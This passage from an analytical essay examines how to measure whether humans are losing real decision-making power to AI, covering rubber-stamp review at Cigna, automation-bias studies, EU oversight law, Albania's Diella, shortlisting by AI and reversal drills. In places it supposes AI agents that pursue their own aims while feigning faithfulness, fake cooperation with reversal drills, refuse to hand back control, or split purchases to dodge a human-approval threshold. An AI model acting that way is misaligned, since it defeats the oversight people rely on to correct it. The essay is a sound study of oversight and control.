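People at Cigna still had a good deal of influence, but the doctors who signed did not. Muney's team wrote the list. When managers considered adding a nerve test to it in 2014, they estimated that Cigna would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, and they added it. Anyone who counted offices and credited the doctors with these decisions would have had the right number of humans but misidentified which ones had influence. The doctors' signatures would look the same if an AI system took over writing the list.

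Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test. He lost his first appeal, then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test. The reviewer could overrule Cigna, but the company expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

### How well people catch mistakes

Cigna's records show how long the doctors took, but not how many refusals were wrong. Experiments can measure such errors because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

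| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the veterans went wrong on more than half of the bad suggestions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar results for dermatologists, whose accuracy fell when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, and for flight crews, who cross-checked less when automation was present. Similarly, the professional testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands.

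Warning people that an AI can be wrong may not be enough. Participants in the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) knew that the AI was usually right but not always. In one experiment, simple checking procedures brought no overall advantage, though showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. In the other, participants researched the question online, which would have looked diligent to anyone judging them by effort, but they came away more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

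*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in courts, reports that several recent studies found people often override it. In a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, an American score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. They would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so it determined fewer than 70 per cent of them. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who never saw it. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits.

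A judge who overrides AI advice without becoming more accurate does little to support the case for human oversight. But she clearly has influence, since the defendant's fate depends on her. An indicator of influence should therefore count her overrides even if they don't improve accuracy.

None of these error rates transfers directly to a ministry or an insurer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on the subject as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. Radiologists in an experiment know that their mistakes will not harm a patient, and they do not work under the pressure of a queue of claims, as Cigna's doctors did.

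### Where oversight helped

The best evidence in favour of human checking comes from a technical fault in a tool used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool shows staff a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and the fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information, including what the caller had told them.

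Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. About nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The remaining tenth did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking details.

So the successful overseers had information of their own to check the advice against. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier, more optimistic experiments and concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well because they knew things that the models did not. It predicts that this advantage will shrink as models improve. An AI system with access to every hotline call and file would remove much of the advantage that the staff in Allegheny County had. An official might still know better than the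 system what the public wants from a policy, but that knowledge helps her mostly in setting the goal and little in checking individual claims.

Overseers' working conditions also matter. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overseers need to know that they may overrule the system, practise on cases known to be wrong, see how confident the system is, and be able to slow things down without harming their careers. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

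### How courts and legislators treat a token human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects on them are serious. An obvious way around this rule is to have a person sign the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought the review was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions.

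In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and maintained that it merely supplied information, while the bank decided. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also noted that, on SCHUFA's reading, the bank alone would owe the applicant an explanation, though only SCHUFA could give one.

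An analyst measuring influence could ask, as the court did, what the bank did with the score. If a bank lends to 1 in 200 applicants whose scores fall just below its usual limit, the score determines the outcome, whatever the loan officer's job title. If it lends to 60 in 200, the officers are making some of the decisions. The ruling gives applicants rights against the maker of the score, but it does not give loan officers back any say.

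Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

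These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. If the later dates hold, there will be little record before 2028 of how regulators distinguish real oversight from a formality.

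The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. The studies of judges and hotline staff suggest that some agencies could do this, but most have never tried to.

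### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella holds no office, and Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* notes that it is missing from the president's list of ministers. The decree appointing Rama makes him responsible for setting up and running Diella, and the Council of Ministers' list of government members repeats this beside his name. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

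On 8 October 2026 a majority of the Constitutional Court's judges refused a request from 39 opposition members of parliament to strike out the wording about Diella. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) gives the court's announcement in full. The judges declared that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. But they found that they could not review the decrees, because the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government, the wording affected only the prime minister, and there was no actual office-holder whose appointment the court could examine. The decrees therefore stay in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes, and Rama answers for Diella.

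All of Albania's ministers are human, despite headlines calling the AI system Diella a minister, so a count of human ministers would have been accurate. It would also have fairly reflected who makes decisions, because Diella seems to decide nothing. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, described Diella to DW in 2025 as "just a chatbot", and told DW in 2026 that there was still no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

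Control over Albania's public contracts could shift without any change in the number of human office-holders. Prime Minister Edi Rama has said that Diella, the country's AI minister, will eventually help to evaluate tenders. Rama would be legally answerable for every contract, but whoever could alter the system might be choosing the winners. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. The Council of Ministers' draft law, *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale*, would align Albania fully with the EU's AI Act and so introduce its duty of human oversight.

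### Legislators and officials who receive AI drafts

Votes raise the same problem as signatures. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A small version of this happened in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023, when the city council unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, had asked for a rule that residents should not have to pay for replacements. ChatGPT added two terms he had not asked for, a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter and an exemption from water bills if the city missed it.

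Governments have since adopted the method openly. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a new office to use AI in drafting and reviewing legislation, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. In the United States, ProPublica's *Government by AI?* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard at a demonstration that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, and the department's general counsel told them that rules need only be good enough.

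Davidson's finance minister, who leaves the drafting to an AI that knows the whole tax code, would gain influence from it because she knows what she wants and can tell whether the draft achieves it. An official who asks for a rule on some subject, skims 200 pages and signs has chosen little beyond the subject. The published rule would carry a human signature in both cases. If the government kept and released the AI's draft, an outsider could compare it with the final text and see whether the changes followed the official's known aims. Few changes might mean either a good draft or an official who didn't read it closely, so it is more useful to compare the draft with the instructions, which immediately reveals the Porto Alegre deadline.

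### The King's customs officers

Kulveit's favourite illustration of an office without power is the British monarch's relationship to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings helped decide what those bodies collected and could spend the money. The authority still acts in the King's name, but Charles III could not lower the duties on wine if he wanted to.

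One reader objected that British monarchs did not lose their powers through a smooth, gradual process. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The American colonies broke away over taxes, Louis XVI was guillotined in France, and later British monarchs learned from these events to yield power peacefully. The reader argued that the proper analogy would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while others surrendered peacefully, which is the familiar takeover scenario rather than gradual disempowerment.

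The objection is right about how the loss began. It took a civil war and an invasion to establish, by 1689, that kings could not raise taxes without Parliament's consent. But some powers faded later without a fight. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, although no law has ever abolished the right to refuse. It is hard to say whether monarchs stopped refusing more out of fear or out of habit.

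The case is strong evidence that an office can outlive its power by three centuries while the ceremonies and documents hardly change. It is much weaker evidence that office-holders lose power to their own servants without a struggle, because the kings resisted, and they lost to Parliament, which controlled taxes and could raise an army. Officials are inviting AI in, and AI systems that draft and advise have no comparable power base of their own, at least until a government cannot run without them.

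### Offices that decide, refuse or only sign

British monarchs first decided laws, then could refuse them, and now just sign them, all while holding the same office. An indicator of legal authority would have to sort today's offices in the same way, by what would happen if the holder wanted something different.

| Kind of office | What happens if the holder disagrees with the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
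| Deciding | The outcome follows the holder's view | A judge who treats a risk score as one fact among several |
| Refusing | The proposal fails, but the holder cannot choose what replaces it | The outside reviewer of an insurance claim |
| Signing | The outcome stays the same, or someone else signs | A doctor approving refusals in batches |

If office-holders make the decisions themselves, outcomes should depend on who holds the office. Many courts and agencies assign cases more or less at random, which gives outsiders a natural experiment. Suppose each of the ten officials in the benefits agency receives 1,000 similar claims, and the AI recommends refusing about 300 of them. If one official refuses 180 and another 390, they are deciding, because chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 30. They may be deciding badly, but claimants' incomes depend on them. If all ten refuse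 almost exactly the number the AI recommends, either they agree with it or they are not reviewing the claims, and the analyst needs other evidence to tell which.

An office that can refuse is harder to recognise, because its holder may approve nearly everything for good reasons. The analyst should look at the rare refusals and find out whether they lasted. A refusal counts for little if the same proposal goes through a month later under another signature, or if the official who refused is moved to another post. When there are no refusals, the number of consecutive approvals matters. If appeals or audits show that 2 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong, an official who caught half of the errors would refuse 1 case in 100. The chance of such an official approving 500 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If an unused veto is deterring bad proposals, the proposals should change soon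 after a new official with different views takes over.

Very short review times are the simplest sign that an official approves decisions without examining them. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna's scorecards and dashboards show that insurers already record how long their doctors take, so a regulator could request those logs now. Long review times prove less, since an official can leave a file open without reading it. Planting known errors among the cases would be a better test. Auditors could also pick a few approvals from the previous week and ask the official to explain them without seeing the AI's summary. For example, a doctor who had examined van Terheyden's claim would at least have known what the blood test was for.

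## Measures based on who makes decisions

Asking a doctor to explain last week's approval tests one office-holder. Several researchers want to measure decisions across a whole economy or state. Kulveit and colleagues proposed many of the measures that others now discuss:

- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make
- how much AI systems spend without supervision, compared with what people spend
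- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of workers and owners
- the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow the law

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have measured any of the first three for a whole economy, but surveys come close to measuring parts of them.

### What surveys have measured

The closest figure to a measure of the fraction of decisions made by AI comes from an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 chief executives. They estimated that AI made 25 per cent of operational decisions without human intervention, and expected 48 per cent by 2030. The estimate covers only decisions that a company can reduce to consistent rules, such as when to reorder stock. It excludes most decisions that Kulveit and colleagues would call major, such as whether to buy a competitor. For those, 64 per cent of the executives were comfortable relying on input from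 AI, but this is weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

In December 2026 the consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of them let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, 21 per cent let agents start payments, and 19 per cent let them sign contracts. These are percentages of organisations, so an organisation counts the same whether its agents make one such decision or thousands. If organisations were the same size and agents made one in fifty material decisions at each of the 41 per cent, agents would make less than 1 per cent of all such decisions (0.41 × 0.02).

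Results from other surveys vary widely. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human approval. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that just over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. But *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that 90 per cent of retailers, 85 per cent of construction firms and every wholesaler surveyed limited agents to looking things up. The surveys covered different industries and worded their questions differently, so all of them could be accurate.

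Even results from the same survey can change implausibly fast. In July 2026, 75 per cent of VentureBeat's respondents with autonomous agents let them change live software with only automated tests as a check, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, interprets the drop as growing hesitancy. But companies rarely change their plans that quickly, so part of the drop may reflect a change in who answered.

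For spending, the nearest figures come from consumers. EY (2026) reported in March that, of more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets, 16 per cent had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority who defines its limits* reports that 10 per cent had used agents to buy things and 11 per cent had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. Neither figure measures how much money was involved. Unsupervised spending is also an ambiguous sign of who made the decision, because a family whose AI system refills the fridge from the family's own list, within a budget, has given a standing order, much as it might for rent.

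AI's share of GDP depends on whether an analyst counts what AI suppliers are paid or how much work AI does. Suppose an insurer earns 100, pays 5 of it to an AI supplier, and has AI do half of its work. AI's share is 5 per cent based on the fee and 50 per cent based on the work. If competition between suppliers then cuts the fee to 1, the fee-based share falls to 1 per cent, although AI does as much work as before. Davidson expects competition to push AI pay down like this, so a share based on fees could shrink while AI took over the economy. National accounts don't settle which measure to use, because they treat AI as a kind of software.

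Researchers could measure the complexity of legislation today by counting words and cross-references, but a rising count would not show that AI was responsible, because laws grew long and tangled well before anyone used AI to write them. A shorter law can also be more worrying than a longer one. If a parliament replaces 400 pages of benefit rules with one sentence telling an agency's AI system to set fair payments, the statute book becomes simpler, but the rules that matter move into a system that legislators can't read.

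### Which groups can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux ask which groups of participants could settle a decision, instead of counting decisions. Such a group, called a decisive coalition, is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) defines a minimal winning coalition the same way. Moon and Boudreaux's model uses three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

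For each kind of decision, an analyst would have to work out separately which coalitions could make it. An ordinary American law needs a simple majority in both chambers of Congress, whereas a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the state legislatures.

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority and two of its members are AI systems, so humans hold 60 per cent of the seats. Any three members can pass a motion, and there are ten possible groups of three. Six contain one AI and two humans, three contain both AIs and one human, and one is entirely human. Nine of the ten therefore contain an AI.

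| AI members | Human-held seats | Minimal coalitions with an AI | Entirely human | Entirely AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI, but this figure overstates AI influence, because all ten also include a human and the three humans can pass anything they agree on. Humans fill 18 of the 30 places in the ten coalitions, or 60 per cent, the same as their share of seats. Average membership of the minimal coalitions always equals the share of seats when votes are equal, so the last two columns are more useful. With a third AI on the committee, humans can no longer pass anything without an AI, and the AIs can pass anything without a human.

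Counting coalitions this way also treats the two AI members as independent, but if they are copies of one model, they may always vote alike. If they do, and the three humans vote as if tossing coins, the pair is on the winning side unless all three humans oppose it. It therefore wins seven votes in eight, while each human wins five in eight. On the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a voter could change the result by switching sides, the pair has half of the power with 40 per cent of the seats.

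The coalitions also don't show whom the AI members serve. If each AI member votes as a thousand absent shareholders have instructed, more people may have a say than when five humans sat on the committee.

### Who chooses the options

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence over decisions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in them. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

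Measures based on who votes can miss an AI system's influence over which options reach the vote. Suppose humans hold all five seats on a committee, and an AI system reads ten bids for a river crossing and sends the committee three, all for bridges. The human-held share of seats is 100 per cent, and all ten possible three-member majorities are entirely human. But every member would have preferred a tunnel, which the system left off the list. The committee votes unanimously for the best of the three bridges, and neither the measures nor the minutes show that the shortlist changed the outcome.

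An analyst can correct the count by treating the AI system as a participant. A bid wins only if the system lists it and three committee members vote for it, so each of the ten minimal winning coalitions includes the system, which can block any bid. Two AI members with votes could not do that, because the three human members could outvote them. AI may therefore have more power when it lists the bids for five human members than when it holds two of the five votes. The system loses its veto if any member can add a bid to the list, provided that the member knows the bid exists.

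Shortlists of this kind are already common in business. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) mentions recruiters who review a list of candidates that AI has drawn up, credit officers who receive a risk score, and procurement directors who see suppliers already ranked.

Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. The override rate would not reveal the AI's influence on the tunnel decision, because the committee never rejects anything it was shown. A better test would give a second committee all ten bids and count how often its choice was missing from the shortlist. Its choice would be missing seven times in ten if the shortlist of three were random, and almost never if the system served the committee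 well.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be an AI system or a human dictator, so an analyst has to check who is in it.

### Whether using AI takes away people's say

David Krueger objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that most proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. This objection applies to every count of AI decisions. Davidson's finance minister gets the tax system she wants by leaving the drafting to AI, and she adds one to the count, just as a minister who signs whatever the AI drafts does. The indicators on *Tracking AI Influence* have the same problem.

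Krueger suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job, and proposes several signs that people are losing influence over decisions.

One measure is how well people can predict a system's behaviour, which may decline. Krueger compares an artist who carries out a specific vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. Prediction is a good test of whether people direct a system, but a weaker test of whether they influence it. A chess player who uses a stronger engine can't predict its moves, but she can predict that it will try to win, which may be all she wants. Charles III can predict his tax authority's behaviour quite well but can't change it.

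**Self-report.** It is easy to ask people whether they have less say in decisions, and they may notice losses that outsiders would miss. But they may not report a loss if they enjoy the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* found cases of AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

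People may approve AI decisions without examining them. Investigators can check for this by planting errors that reviewers ought to reject. Radiologists and software testers have done badly on such tests.

A commenter on Krueger's post thought the last test was a good idea but too narrow, because it would concentrate on errors that investigators expect and can easily construct. It would also miss slow responses to correctly identified failures and institutional reasons for not acting, such as fear of legal liability. Suppose auditors plant 100 errors at an insurer. Reviewers notice 80 but report only 40, because a court could later demand the record of each report, and managers correct 10 before the decisions take effect. A test of attention would score the insurer at 80 per cent, although people changed the outcome in only 10 per cent of cases. Auditors can avoid this mistake by following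 each error until somebody corrects it or the decision takes effect.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal way to separate good advice from bad. Its index for one person is, in words,

disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can expect to achieve with the adviser.

Both terms are scored against the goals she had at the start. Suppose she could have achieved 70 alone. If a few years of relying on an AI adviser leave her with 55, the index is 15. If the adviser brings her to 90, the index is −20. She uses AI equally heavily in both cases but the index differs, so this measure avoids Krueger's objection in principle.

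However, nobody observes the 70. Researchers could estimate it by randomly giving an adviser to some people and not others, but only while enough people still manage without one. The paper also leaves for future work cases where advice changes what a person wants. If an adviser gradually persuades someone to want what it can easily supply, she will feel satisfied, and only a record of her original goals will show that they changed.

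### Power among companies, governments and citizens

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose an index with a different subject. It would track how power is distributed among the groups that shape AI, including technology companies, governments, academics and civil society. They start from Dahl's definition of power and break the relation between an actor A and an actor B into parts that experts could score:

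| Part | Example: a cloud company (A) and a hospital (B) |
|---|---|
| Bases: the resources A can draw on | The company owns the data centre |
| Means: how A uses them | It threatens to raise prices |
| Scope: which of B's actions A can affect | The hospital's choice of AI model, but not its choice of surgeons |
| Degree: how likely B is to comply | Nine hospitals in ten would switch models |
| Costs: what it costs A to press and B to refuse | Moving to another supplier would take the hospital a year |

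A human-held share covers only the first row. Kim and colleagues say that common mistakes in measuring power include reducing it to resources such as money and reducing it to a single number.

For now the index is a framework without data. Kim and colleagues follow a ten-step handbook for building indices and concentrate on the first step, deciding what to measure. For the remaining steps they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

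The index would help with a weakness of the human-held shares, because it could rise when a few companies gained power over everyone else. But it measures power between groups of people and their organisations, and assumes that humans still run those organisations. If AI agents took over decisions inside companies, ministries and campaign groups at the same rate, the balance between those groups, and therefore the index, might not change.

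### Reversal drills

In a reversal drill, people take back a decision that AI has been making and make it themselves for a set time. Observers record whether they succeed, how long it takes and what it costs. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a similar measure, a benchmark of whether organisations could restore human decision-making. The benchmark would require organisations to keep the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

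In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says people might be unable to take power back because the AI systems in control might not agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, or removing AI from many connected processes could be too expensive. A drill can reveal all three problems. It also helps distinguish delegating a decision from permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines as also requiring that people have lost every realistic way of getting the decision back.

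Suppose a city lets AI run its traffic lights and holds a drill every second year in which engineers take over. In the first year, the engineers take over within two hours, and the extra congestion costs $50,000 a week. In the third, they need three days, and the extra congestion costs $600,000 a week. In the fifth, they need two weeks, the extra congestion costs $4 million a week, and the mayor hands the lights back to the AI within the month. The city owns the lights and employs the engineers throughout, but it becomes less able to run the lights without AI. Because of the drills, it can see this decline from the third year on, without waiting for an emergency.

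Drills might add to what surveys can measure. In EY's December survey, according to EconoTimes, 65 per cent of leaders said they could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately, but the survey did not make them try. Stopping an agent is also the easiest kind of reversal, since it leaves open who will do the agent's work afterwards. Arm China's directors could truthfully have said in May 2020 that they had the power to dismiss their chief executive, but he stayed in control after they voted to remove him the next month.

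The share of actions that could be undone is also an unreliable substitute. An agent can make ten thousand changes to a company's program, any one of which a person could undo, and leave a program that nobody there could rebuild. The software company Cosmic, summarising Anthropic's study of AI agents, reports that only 0.8 per cent of their actions appeared to be irreversible, but a figure based on single actions can miss this cumulative effect.

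Drills have weaknesses too:

- They can disrupt services that people depend on, so hospitals and power grids would probably rehearse on simulations or on small parts of the system.
- A drill in one place can exaggerate what everyone could do at once. If 100 hospitals each pass with the help of the same ten emergency engineers, they could not all pass in the same week.
- An AI system that recognises a drill could cooperate with it and resist a real reversal, the same problem that limits audits of recorded owners.
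- A cheap reversal shows that people have control, but they might still lose a market or an election by using it.

### Four economies compared

These measures are easier to compare in invented economies, where we know in advance how much influence humans have. In each of the four below, humans are the registered holders of everything.

In the first, people direct firms and ministries and use AI as a tool. In the second, AI agents run nearly everything and faithfully carry out what owners and voters want. In the third, AI agents run nearly everything in people's names but pursue their own aims, and they treat people well enough to avoid trouble. In the fourth, twelve people own everything in equal shares, hold all the important offices, and have faithful AI agents working for them.

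| Measure | People direct | Faithful agents | Unfaithful agents | Twelve owners | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-held share of capital | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | All four |
| Human-held share of compute | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | All four |
| Human-held share of offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | All four |
| Major decisions made mainly by AI | Few | Most | Most | Most | The three run by AI |
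| Unsupervised AI spending | Low | High | High | High | The three run by AI |
| AI's share of GDP, by work done | Low | High | High | High | The three run by AI |
| Complexity of legislation | Moderate | High or low | High or low | High or low | Possibly all four |
| Minimal coalitions, by recorded votes | Large groups | Large groups | Large groups | Seven people | All but the twelve owners |
| People can predict what systems do | Yes | Broadly | Perhaps | Owners can | Possibly faithful and unfaithful agents |
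| People report a loss of say | Few | Few | Few | Most | All but the twelve owners |
| Planted errors that people catch | Many | Few | Few | Few | The three run by AI |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Low | Low | Low | High | All but the twelve owners |
| Reversal drills | Cheap success | Costly success | Failure | Success for owners only | None, if the AI doesn't fake them |

The human-held shares do worst, but Kulveit and colleagues' counts of AI activity also fail to make the most important distinction, between faithful and unfaithful agents. Someone who relied on these counts would see the same danger in an economy run by faithful agents as in one run by unfaithful agents, and might dismantle the first even though it served people well. Planting errors to see whether people catch them has the same fault. People who have had faithful agents for years have little reason to keep checking them,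 so they would miss most of the errors even though they were getting what they wanted.

Three measures together distinguish all four economies. The fraction of decisions that AI mainly makes identifies the first, the size of the smallest coalition identifies the fourth, and reversal drills distinguish the second from the third. Drills would be the best choice for an analyst who could use only one measure, but unfaithful agents also have more reason to defeat drills than the other two. A real economy would have faithful agents in some industries and unfaithful ones in others, so its results would be less clear than those in the table.

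### Meeting the target on paper

If governments reward or punish companies according to a measure, companies will look for the easiest way to improve their scores. They can use nominees to raise a human-held share, and decision measures leave at least as much room for manipulation, because companies themselves usually describe what counts as a decision and who made it. Suppose a law requires human approval for any purchase above $1 million. An AI system can avoid the delay by splitting a $10 million purchase into eleven purchases of about $909,000 each.

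Override rates are a worse measure, because trying to raise them does harm. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 yes-or-no benefit claims and gets 20 wrong. A ministry wants evidence of human oversight, so it tells officials to override 5 per cent of decisions. An official with no time to read the files reverses 50 at random. The ministry can then report a 5 per cent override rate, but on average the official has corrected one error and created 49, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 68.

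Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. A company could meet such a rule with a committee of five humans who choose from a shortlist written by an AI system. To be useful, the rule would need to cover whoever sets the options and require that members can add their own.

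Statistical offices have long handled part of this problem by promising companies that their individual answers will not be used against them. A government could do the same here by publishing the fraction of decisions made by AI in each industry and keeping company figures confidential. That removes much of the reason to cheat, but regulators then can't use the figures to act against a particular company. They would need drills for that, since a drill requires the company to do something in front of an observer.

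### What the data would cost

Shareholders are easy to count because the law already requires companies to list them. No law requires companies to list their major decisions, and many could not produce such a list for their AI systems. Zorz reports that only 49 per cent of organisations can audit every action their agents take. Georgia CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026) describes a study of 2,000 technology executives, 70 per cent of whom said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

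Where records exist, investigators could estimate the fraction of decisions that AI mainly makes, to within about 3 percentage points, from a random sample of about 1,070 decisions (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03²). If each decision took half a working day of interviews and reading, the sample would take one person around two and a half years. Covering 20 industries would take about 50 people a full year, which a large country's statistical office could manage.

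Access to companies would be harder to get than staff, and without a legal duty to take part, the companies that refused might be the ones with the most to hide. Consultancies and software suppliers have run opinion surveys instead. These are quick and cheap, but EY and IBM both sell help with managing AI, so a finding that companies need better controls also helps them sell their services. Neither firm checked executives' answers against a sample of actual decisions.

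Drills cost the most per company, because someone has to do the AI system's work while it is switched off. A government could hold them where failure would matter most, such as payment systems, water supplies and the largest data centres, and choose a few other companies at random each year. If a drill costs a company a week's profit from one product line, a company with a one in fifty chance of selection each year would lose that amount about once every fifty years on average.
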